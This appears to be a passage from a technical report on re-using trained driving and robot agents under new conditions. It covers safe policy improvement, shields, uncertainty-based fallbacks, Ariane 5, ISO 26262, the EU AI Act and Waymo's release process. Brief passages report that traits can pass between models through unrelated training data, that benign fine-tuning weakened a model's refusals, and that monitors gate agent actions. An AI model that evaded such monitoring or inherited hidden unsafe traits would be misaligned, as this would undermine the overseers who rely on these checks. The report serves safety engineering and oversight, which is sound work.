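With distillation, the new network need not keep any of the old weights, so its behaviour depends on how well it copies the old agent and on which situations the training covers. If it chooses the same action as the old agent in 99.9% of decisions, it will still differ about 12 times on a twenty-minute trip of 12,000 decisions, and one of those could be at a pedestrian crossing.

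A good copy can cause problems too, because it may reproduce the teacher's faults. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by Cloud and colleagues in which behavioural traits passed from one model to another through training data that seemed unrelated to those traits. If this also happens with driving or robot policies, removing every visibly bad example from the teacher's recordings might not be enough. Nobody has shown that it does, but the copy is still worth testing for the teacher's known faults.

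### Changing the policy only where there is enough data

A more cautious kind of further training keeps the old policy wherever the evidence for a change is thin. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start with recordings of the old policy at work. They count how often each action occurs in each state and set a minimum count, $N_{\min}$:

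- If an action has a lower count, the new policy gives it exactly the same probability as the old one did.
- The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated return.

Suppose a car has reached one kind of junction 1,000 times. The old policy waited 60% of the time, crept forward 38% of the time and drove straight on 2% of the time. If $N_{\min}$ is 100, driving straight on has too few recordings, only 20, so its probability stays at 2% however good or bad the results look. If creeping forward has a higher estimated return than waiting, its probability rises to 98%.

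Let $M$ be the true environment and $\hat{M}$ the model of it that the recordings give. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy satisfies

$$J_M(\pi_{\text{new}}) \geq J_M(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \zeta$$

The possible loss $\zeta$ is

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \Big(J_{\hat{M}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_{\hat{M}}(\pi_{\text{old}})\Big)$$

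Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the improvement the model predicts. A higher $N_{\min}$ makes the first term smaller but leaves fewer actions that training can change. If no action reaches the minimum, the new policy is the same as the old one.

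The guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. Laroche and colleagues used a 25-cell grid with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.95.

With returns between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, keeping the first term to 0.1 would take about 33 million recordings of each action that the new policy may change. This number grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, so the formula is unusable for city traffic.

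The method did better in experiments than the formula suggests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets, trained on each, and compared the average result and the average of the worst 1%. Their method beat existing methods on both measures. A variant that can also reduce the probability of a poorly recorded action lacks the original method's guarantee, but it was usually even safer because it could drop actions that looked bad.

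Later versions relax some of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict minimum count with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the guarantee to owners who have recordings of the old policy but not the policy itself.

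These guarantees apply only to the environment where the recordings were made. Boston recordings can support a better policy for Boston, but improving the policy for Singapore this way would require recordings of it driving in Singapore, which means letting it drive there before it is good enough. The guarantees are also relative to the unchanged policy. The unchanged Boston policy has a 42% success rate in Singapore, so being almost certainly no worse than that is far from enough to justify release.

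### Why safe training data can produce an unsafe policy

An owner might instead try to make the training data safe. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, start with a pool of recorded runs, some of which exceeded a safety budget. A network learns to score runs from comparisons of short clips that record only which clip looks safer. The method keeps the highest-scoring runs and trains a policy to imitate them.

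To decide how many runs to keep, it takes 200 random runs from the pool and checks whether each exceeded the budget. It then either certifies a selection or refuses. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\text{a selection is certified and more than } 25\% \text{ of its runs are unsafe}\big] \leq 10\%$$

This formula doesn't include the policy, which may make small errors that carry it into situations absent from the recordings, where it has no example to imitate. Even a perfect set of examples can leave too little room for error. If the budget is 20 and many of the safe runs have a cost of 19, a slightly inaccurate imitation will exceed the budget.

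Haroon and Fleming found both problems. When they trained policies only on runs that had stayed within budget, the policies still exceeded it on 3 of 20 tasks. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the average cost was about 37 against a budget of 20. Their own method selected Swimmer data with 14.5% unsafe runs, below the 25% limit, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 58.9. The margin of error on that average was about 62 because results varied so much between the five training seeds.

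The effect of the data also depends on the training algorithm. On the four tasks with a certificate at the 25% limit, an algorithm that aims for high returns stayed within budget in all 36 runs, though it had exceeded the budget on some of those tasks when trained on the full pool. At a looser limit of 40%, the same algorithm exceeded the budget on every navigation task for at least one selection, while plain imitation stayed within budget in 22 of 24 cases. A third algorithm did worse on one task with the certified data than with the full pool, probably because the certified data was only a fifth of the size.

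The method kept the average cost within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, but it could certify the data for only four. Haroon and Fleming then tested the finished policies separately. The Clopper–Pearson bound on the chance that a run exceeds its budget was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated the whole pool. That is a big improvement, but a car that exceeded its safety budget on more than a fifth of its trips would not be fit for release.

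Every retrained policy therefore needs its own test, on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

### How a shield or a switch works

A fallback limits what the agent can do without changing its weights. A shield checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule. A switching architecture hands control to a simpler controller until the agent can safely resume. Both need a way to tell when the agent's next action would be dangerous.

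Let $K$ be a set of states from which the fallback can keep the rule and stay inside $K$. Let $\text{Next}(s,a)$ be all the states that could follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The switching condition is

$$\text{allow } a \text{ if } \text{Next}(s,a) \subseteq K; \quad \text{otherwise use the fallback}$$

If the system starts in $K$, it never leaves, because the fallback and every action that the condition allows keep it there. This argument works for any agent, including an end-to-end network that nobody understands, which makes it attractive for re-using trained agents.

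But it relies on a correct model of the current state, the possible next states and the fallback's abilities. For example, a lorry that travels at 25 m/s towards a stopped vehicle and can brake at 4 m/s² needs $25^2/(2 \times 4)$, or about 78 metres, to stop. If the agent makes one decision per second, the lorry covers another 25 metres before the next check, so the agent may maintain this speed only while the gap is more than about 103 metres.

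If ice cuts the braking to 1 m/s², the lorry needs about 313 metres to stop. With sensors that reach 200 metres, it can't stop in time, however quickly it reacts. It has to slow to about 19 metres per second before anything appears, if it still makes one decision per second. A shield with the wrong braking figure would allow the higher speed and report no problem.

Switching too late can be disastrous. If the lorry starts braking on a dry road with 60 metres left, it hits the stopped vehicle at about 12 metres per second, or 43 km/h. Switching needlessly is also a problem, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash and a car that keeps stopping is not much use. At ten decisions a second, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause about 1.2 needless interventions per twenty-minute trip.

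If the system can estimate the probability $p$ that the agent is about to cause a serious failure, it should switch when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

where $C$ is the cost of a needless switch and $L$ the loss from failing to switch. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the system should switch at a probability of about 0.1%. A probability that small is hard to estimate well, especially in a new city.

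### Braking rules in a driving simulator

In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) used simple braking rules to protect a learning agent as it followed another car. One rule uses the headway, the distance to the car ahead divided by the agent's speed. The other uses the time to collision, the same distance divided by the difference between the two cars' speeds.

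| Headway (seconds) | Minimum braking | Time to collision (seconds) | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.6 | None | More than 2.5 | None |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | 50% to 20% | 1.5 to 2.5 | 50% to 0% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 100% to 50% | 1.0 to 1.5 | 100% to 50% |
| 0.5 or less | 100% | 1.0 or less | 100% |

The car brakes at the highest level set by the agent, the headway rule or the time-to-collision rule. If it is travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 20, its headway is 1.2 seconds and its time to collision is six seconds. The headway rule then requires 40% braking and the time-to-collision rule requires none, so the car brakes at 40%, or harder if the agent sets a higher level.

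Over 5,000 training episodes of up to five minutes each, the agent crashed 30 times without the rules and never with them. The rules also helped a deliberately poor agent with a very small network. It crashed in all 120 test episodes after training without the rules, and in none after training with them.

Kuutti and colleagues switched the rules off for the final tests, so the 120 test crashes reflect what the agent had learned from the rules and are not evidence for a fallback in service. The crash-free training is better evidence for a live fallback, but only on a straight road with one other vehicle. The rules also ignore how slippery the road is.

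### Braking when the agent is uncertain

Instead of a rule about distances, the switch can use the agent's own uncertainty. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten networks to drive a simulated 16-metre lorry on a one-way motorway. Each network estimates the return from every possible action. The uncertainty about an action is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their average:

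$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q_1(s,a),\ldots,Q_{10}(s,a)}{\text{average of } Q_1(s,a),\ldots,Q_{10}(s,a)}$$

If the estimates of an action's return average 50 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.5/50 = 0.01, which was typical in familiar traffic. The lorry takes the action with the highest average return among those with uncertainty below 0.02. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

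The researchers then placed a stopped vehicle 300 metres ahead, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. The agents had not encountered a stationary vehicle in training. A standard agent braked too late and hit the vehicle. The ten networks also estimated the highest return for keeping the current speed, but their uncertainty exceeded the limit as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, so the lorry braked hard and stopped in time.

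In another scene, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, far faster than any in training. The standard agent changed lanes and caused a crash. The ten networks' uncertainty about changing lanes was above 0.025, so the lorry stayed in its lane and slowed gently until the car had passed. A slightly higher limit of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change.

These are individual scenes, so they don't give a collision rate. Hoel and colleagues switched the uncertainty limit off in their ordinary tests, so it's not known how often it would have made the lorry brake unnecessarily. They think a formal safety guarantee would probably need a separate layer underneath.

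The ten networks can agree and still be wrong, because they all learned from the same kind of traffic and could share a mistake. An agent like the one in CoinRun, which ran straight past the coin, might show no uncertainty at all. In a very different city, the car could have the opposite problem and keep braking because almost everything is unfamiliar.

### Driving models with rule-based help

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger driving experiment, leaves the networks unchanged and adds hand-designed skills for merging, passing obstacles and obeying traffic rules. A skill can control the speed while the network keeps steering, and a safety filter checks the combined command.

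Handing control back to the network is also risky, because the network may repeat the mistake that led to the switch. After a merge, the system therefore returns control on a trial basis. It monitors the car's motion and switches back to the skill if the network can't continue.

| Test in simulation | Driving network | Alone | With ROSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, routes completed successfully | SimLingo | 67% | 89% |
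| Bench2Drive, routes completed successfully | AutoMoT | 75% | 93% |
| Longest6, driving score | SimLingo | 22 | 47 |
| Longest6, driving score | AutoMoT | 25 | 52 |

The Longest6 results are the better evidence of how the system would perform on new tasks, because Huang and colleagues kept those 36 routes for testing. They improved the system by studying its runs on Bench2Drive and another benchmark. They developed it with AutoMoT, but SimLingo gained about as much as AutoMoT.

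The gains come from the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the safety filter or the switching contributed. The system still failed on 7% to 11% of the Bench2Drive routes. These results strongly support adding help to an old agent before paying for a new one, but they give little support for releasing either on real roads.

### A fault that the current task hides

An agent may also need help because the machine it controls has changed. For example, a self-driving car used only on straight motorways never has to steer sharply. If its steering motor loses half its strength, the fault may not show until the owner sends the car into a city.

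Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a fault dormant. Under the current policy $\pi_0$, every possible rollout is exactly as likely with the fault as without it:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{healthy}}(\text{rollout} \mid \pi_0) = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{faulty}}(\text{rollout} \mid \pi_0)$$

More recordings of the current task can't reveal the fault, even if there are millions of them. The agent has to do something different. Their method uses a small number of probing actions, before anyone knows what the next task will be:

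1. It moves one motor at a time and compares the response with what a model predicts for a healthy motor and for a weak one. If a healthy joint would turn 10 degrees and this one turns 6, the motor probably has about 60% of its strength.
2. It updates the probability that each motor is the faulty one. It uses the strength estimate only if the evidence favours a fault in that motor over no fault at all.
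3. It spends a few more probes on the uncertainty that matters most for future tasks.
4. It corrects the policy by sending stronger commands to the weak motor. At 60% strength, it multiplies them by about 1.67, up to the motor's limit.
5. For each possible task, it calculates a lower bound on the corrected policy's return. It releases the policy if that bound reaches the required level and uses the fallback otherwise.

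If the model predicts an average return of $\hat{\mu}$ with standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$, and the allowed error is $\alpha$, the lower bound is

$$L = \hat{\mu} - \hat{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the square root is 3. A predicted return of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a bound of 0.86, which meets a required level of 0.85. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the bound falls to 0.80 and the fallback takes over, even though the predicted return is the same.

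The method had the highest return on four of the six simulated robots tested. The gain was large for a hopping robot (0.994, compared with 0.892 for the best alternatives) and tiny for a swimming one. The method was more useful for severe faults, with a return of 0.85 across four environments where a motor kept only 20% of its strength, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. For mild faults in two other simulators, it did no better than the best alternatives because noise hid the motor's weak response.

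Finding the fault was often the hard part. The method detected 20% of faults with two probes before the task was revealed, and 48% with four. On a simulated humanoid, it detected 16.5% in the main test, fewer than some competing methods.

The certificates were less reliable than the returns. The results violated 15% of them in one set of tests and 27% in another, which used fault strengths that were missing from part of the calibration. The formula for $L$ holds for any distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation and is usually very cautious, so if an owner had asked for at most 10% errors, violation rates like these would mean that the model's predictions were wrong.

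The second set of tests also showed that the check in step 2 made the system use its fallback far more often while only slightly improving reliability. When Nguyen and Huynh removed the check, fallback use fell from 64% of cases to 15%, the violation rate rose from 27% to 29%, and the average return improved slightly.

The guarantee assumes that at most one motor has changed and that the model is well calibrated. It doesn't cover two weak motors or a bent arm. All the experiments were simulations, and probing a real car would require a place where an unexpected response can't hurt anyone. The lower bound is on return, so compliance with a behavioural rule would need a separate check.

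### When no fallback can help

A fallback can't help once the system has left $K$. The lorry with 60 metres to stop will hit the vehicle ahead whichever controller is driving, unless it has room to swerve. Some systems have no safe stopping state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps going. The fallback must then be able to complete part of the task, such as landing or clearing the crossing, and this ability needs separate evidence.

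The fallback may also share the agent's weakness. If the car's camera misses a school bus in fog, a shield that uses the same camera will allow the car to pass the bus. A separate sensor would help, provided that fog doesn't make it fail too.

A fallback that works for one task can fail when the task changes. A car in trouble in Boston can pull over to the right, but in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, the same manoeuvre could take it across the road towards oncoming vehicles. An owner who moves an agent to a new city has to test its fallback there too.

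Stopping a language-model agent is often easy but may come too late. A monitor can block a payment or an email before the agent sends it. Switching the agent off afterwards doesn't undo either one, so the monitor has to check any action the owner can't reverse before the agent takes it.

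## What do engineering standards and law require when a system is put to a new use?

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The software that failed had worked on Ariane 4, and nobody had tested it on Ariane 5's trajectory. Current standards and laws are meant to prevent such mistakes by requiring someone to compare the new use with the old one. But these rules were mostly written for systems whose assumptions an engineer can list, which is hard to do for a trained agent.

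### How Ariane 5 lost its guidance

The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement. One was active and the other was on standby. They had identical hardware and software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

1. One part of the software aligned the units while the rocket stood on the pad. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because on earlier Ariane rockets this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would share the same software.
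2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number that depended on this velocity became too large to convert into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
3. Nothing protected that conversion against an overflow, so the error shut down the standby unit. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
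5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The boosters tore loose, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had known that such errors were possible. They had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about this variable on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept it below the limit, so no number of successful Ariane 4 launches would have revealed the fault.

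The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference units, so the tests of the units omitted it too. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real units, partly because the engineers considered the units fully qualified. After the accident, simulations with the units' software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use, and include the trajectory in specifications and tests.

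An engineer could have found the unprotected conversion by reading the Ariane code. A neural network has no comparable line of code to inspect, so its owner has to rely more on testing it under the new conditions.

### Components built for assumed conditions

Carmakers often re-use components, and the vehicle-safety standard ISO 26262 gives them formal ways to do it. The standard isn't law. But the German electrical industry association ZVEI argues in *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020) that compliance is necessary in practice, because most contracts with electronics suppliers require it and a manufacturer may need it to defend itself in court.

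A supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", meaning a component for vehicles it doesn't yet know. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the part of the standard that contains guidelines, includes a worked example for software. The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and conditions of use, builds the component to meet them, and lists them in a safety manual. As ZVEI explains, the company that installs the component then has to:

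- check that the assumed safety requirements match those of its own vehicle;
- make sure the assumed conditions of use hold;
- add safety measures or reject the component if they don't;
- follow the manual and justify any departure from it.

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, write these assumptions as contracts:

$$C = \langle A, G \rangle$$

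Under a contract, a component guarantees the behaviour $G$ if the assumptions $A$ about its surroundings hold. Some contracts must hold in every setting, while others apply only in particular ones. One example of such a component is software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position and is re-used in two construction machines.

A contract like this is much harder to write for the Boston driving policy. One obvious assumption is that traffic keeps to the right. A user in Singapore would see that this is false there and could mirror the map to make it true. But mirroring recovered very little of the lost success in Wang and colleagues' test, so the contract would also have to cover features such as lane widths and junction layouts, and nobody knows exactly which values the policy needs. The developer could instead write a contract that covers only the conditions in which the policy passed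 tests, but the guarantee would be only as good as those tests.

The standard also requires the user to deal with any functions in a component that the new vehicle doesn't need, for instance by making sure that nothing activates them. This rule fits Ariane's alignment software well. An end-to-end network, however, usually has no separate function to switch off, because the same weights serve many purposes.

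Šljivo and colleagues add that a safety element out of context can be part of a vehicle-level function but not all of it. A network that turns camera images into steering commands does most of the driving. It might still qualify as a software component, but its assumptions would have to cover nearly everything that can happen on a road.

### Arguments from earlier use

ISO 26262 also lets a company rely on a component's service record, through a "proven-in-use argument". The requirements are in ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), this is one of the exceptional cases in which a company may bypass the standard's whole development process. The component and its conditions of use must be identical or very nearly identical to those of a product already in service.

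The record also has to be long. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites the railway standard EN 50129. For the two most critical safety levels, the standard recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and documentation of even minor changes. By the zero-failure rule, a million hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that failures happen less than about once in 330,000 hours. The rail recommendation therefore depends heavily on the safety analysis that accompanies the record.

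ISO 26262 sets a much higher statistical target. At its strictest safety level, ASIL D, the rate of incidents that could lead to a dangerous failure must be below one per billion hours, with 70% confidence. If there are no incidents, the required time $T$ is

$$e^{-10^{-9}\,T} \leq 0.3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \geq 1.2 \text{ billion hours}$$

A steering component used in millions of cars can reach this target. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 10 million hours, or less than 1% of the target. Waymo also updated its software during that driving, so no single version has driven all those miles.

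*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts the proven-in-use route for learned components that meet the standard's strict criteria. An unchanged network in unchanged conditions could in principle meet them, but most owners who want to re-use an agent intend to change the conditions, the network or both.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that even a slightly different training set can arbitrarily change the internal structure of an end-to-end network, which makes it difficult to re-use parts of earlier safety assessments. They recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning at all. But they also note that two networks can differ greatly inside and still behave similarly. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, and some of the changes to OpenAI Five kept its output exactly the same at first. So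 an update doesn't make all the old evidence worthless, but someone has to show which behaviour has survived, because a model can forget earlier tasks while succeeding at new ones, as the robot models did.

ISO has since published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers machine learning in general but doesn't go into the details of deep neural networks.

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) points out that a traditional safety argument rests on predictions about the system and its surroundings, so engineers have to revisit the argument when those predictions fail. They don't necessarily have to start again. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative Bayesian framework for carrying over part of a self-driving car's operating record when its context changes.

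Doubt about whether the new use is riskier than the old one limits such credit. Suppose an owner is 99% sure that the agent's failure rate in Boston is below some limit, and 90% sure that the rate in a new city is no higher than in Boston. The owner can then be at least 89% sure that the new city's rate is below the limit, because the two doubts add up to at most 11%. Even if more driving in Boston removed the first doubt entirely, the guaranteed confidence would be only 90%. To raise it further, the owner needs evidence about how the two cities differ.

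### Who becomes responsible under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 determines who is legally responsible when a company re-uses someone else's AI system. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

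Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. It defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose.

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider in any of three situations:

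| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market | A consultancy sells another firm's recruitment agent under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | An employer fine-tunes a recruitment agent in a way that affects its accuracy and that the original assessment didn't cover |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | An employer uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants |

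In the last example, the employer could make no technical change to the model and still take on a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. This makes sense because unchanged software can become dangerous in a new use, as it did on Ariane.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. If it did rule this out, the new provider could be responsible for an agent whose training it can't examine.

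These rules mostly don't apply to cars, because the Act leaves their requirements to separate vehicle approval law. So Article 25 wouldn't determine who is responsible for a driving policy that a company moves from one European city to another.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Systems on the market before the duties apply are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. An owner may therefore have a legal reason to keep using an old agent unchanged, even if a newer one would be safer.

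### Does compute track a change in risk?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many agents. Providers have had to document these models since August 2025. A company that modifies such a model can become a provider too.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission gives an indicative answer based on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The company becomes a provider if

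$$\frac{\text{compute used for the modification}}{\text{compute used to train the original model}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is $10^{25}$ calculations if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and $10^{23}$ otherwise. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

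Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and another company fine-tunes the whole model on 10 million tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens if the network stays the same, so the fine-tuning uses less than a millionth of the original compute. The company would need 500,000 times as much data, or 5 trillion tokens, to reach the limit.

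Much smaller changes can affect safety. Fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks made Gemini 2.0 Flash refuse fewer harmful requests, and written "skills" made agents less safe without any training compute. Conversely, a company could plausibly train a model on trillions of tokens to teach it another language without making it much more dangerous.

Compute is therefore a poor measure of a change in risk, and staying below the one-third limit is no evidence that a modified agent still behaves safely. But compute is a practical way to decide who must write the documentation. A company can calculate it before training begins, and the limit spares thousands of small developers from duties meant for large ones. A test based on measured risk would need agreement on which dangers to measure and how. Article 25 applies regardless of compute, so a company that turns a language model into a recruitment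 agent can't avoid responsibility by training it only a little.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software. Whenever new data arrive, a developer may want to retrain a program that detects strokes in brain scans, but a full review of every version would be slow. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

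The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the developer intends to make, such as retraining on new scans or accepting images from another make of scanner.
- A modification protocol sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain and test the program, what results it must achieve, and how users will receive the update.
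- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.

The developer can release a new version without another application if it follows the plan and meets the plan's criteria. A version that fails the criteria is not released. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review. Article 43 of the EU AI Act has a similar but narrower provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

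Such a plan would suit a driving company that adds one similar district after another. The company could commit to fine-tuning on each district's map, testing on 250 newly drawn junctions, and repeating the older districts' tests to detect forgetting. It would also have to set the pass mark before it spent anything on the update. Moving the policy from Boston to Singapore would be much harder to approve this way, because the company would have to specify the right tests before it knew how the policy fails there. The stroke program's developer would have the same difficulty if it wanted the program to detect tumours, and that new use would normally need its own review under the FDA's rules.

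## What must be shown before a driving system enters a new city?

Before a company runs driverless taxis in a new city, it has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, although its cars have never driven there without a human. Miles driven in other cities aren't enough evidence, because fatal crashes are rare and both the software and the streets change. Developers therefore also use simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving, and they open the service gradually. Waymo has published its procedure in some detail. Its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is an example of what such a procedure can miss.

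### What a safety case has to cover

An operational design domain might consist of mapped streets in Austin with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather short of heavy rain. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that Waymo's cars don't accept trips that leave the permitted area. If the weather gets too bad during a trip, the car must stop safely on its own.

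A safety case argues, with evidence, that the risk inside this domain is acceptable. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that somebody can test. For example, the claim that a car will deal safely with Austin's school buses depends on at least four others:

- The car recognises the buses and their stop signals.
- Its software reflects Texas law on when traffic has to stop.
- Once it has stopped, it stays where it is until the signals go off.
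- Staff who answer its questions remotely can tell whether the signals are on.

Recordings from Phoenix may support the claim about recognition, since American school buses look much alike. The claim about Texas law needs new evidence.

Under UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous vehicles, the developer writes a safety case. The standard doesn't prescribe a design process or a particular set of tests. When the domain changes, the developer has to find and update the affected arguments and their evidence.

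ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed, such as a camera that can't pick out a grey lorry in fog. The 2019 edition was mainly for driver assistance, and the 2022 edition also covers higher levels of automation. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A new city can add scenarios of both kinds, so the developer has to search again wherever the city is different. *Risk Management Core* (2023) concludes from this standard and an older one that developers must define how much risk is acceptable, because some remains even when a car behaves exactly as specified. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 sets a number of miles that would be enough.

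### Why 275 million miles would not settle it

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself by mileage alone. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet with no deaths can claim a rate no worse than that, with 95% confidence, after $n$ miles:

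$$\left(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}\right)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US, the fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. Showing that the fleet is 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

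Waymo's fleet reached this scale with 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, but that total combines many software versions and five urban areas. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added at most about 51 million in the next three months. At that pace, one version would have to stay in service for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles, but Waymo began replacing its August 2025 release after 11 weeks.

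Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about the new version. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) write in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo combines tests of the new version with records from earlier versions, where those records remain relevant to the new version's behaviour. People have to judge which records remain relevant, because this can't be determined from the number of miles driven.

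A change of city raises a similar problem. Let $u$ be the share of driving in the new city that involves unfamiliar situations. If $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ is the crash rate in familiar situations and $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ the rate in unfamiliar ones, the overall rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{city}} = (1-u)\,\lambda_{\text{old}} + u\,\lambda_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose 5% of the driving is unfamiliar and crashes are 20 times as frequent there. The overall crash rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times the old one. Driving another hundred million miles in the old cities would make the estimate of $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ more precise but wouldn't help estimate $\lambda_{\text{new}}$.

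### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo enters a new place in steps, according to Webb and colleagues. People drive the cars first, then the software drives with a trained operator who can take over, and finally the cars drive without an operator. Each new software version or significant expansion of the operating domain needs its own decision. When Waymo described this process in October 2020, its cars had driven over 20 million miles with the software in control, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. Waymo necessarily decided to remove the operator long before its driverless record could justify that decision statistically.

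Simulation supplies much of the missing experience. Waymo runs new software through recordings of past drives and calculates what the car would have done. Whenever an operator takes over on a public road, Waymo also simulates what would have happened otherwise. The result depends on a model of how other drivers would have reacted, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that this model is uncertain. Closed-course tests check the simulator, for example by measuring whether a real car brakes as hard as the simulated one.

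Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for approving a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
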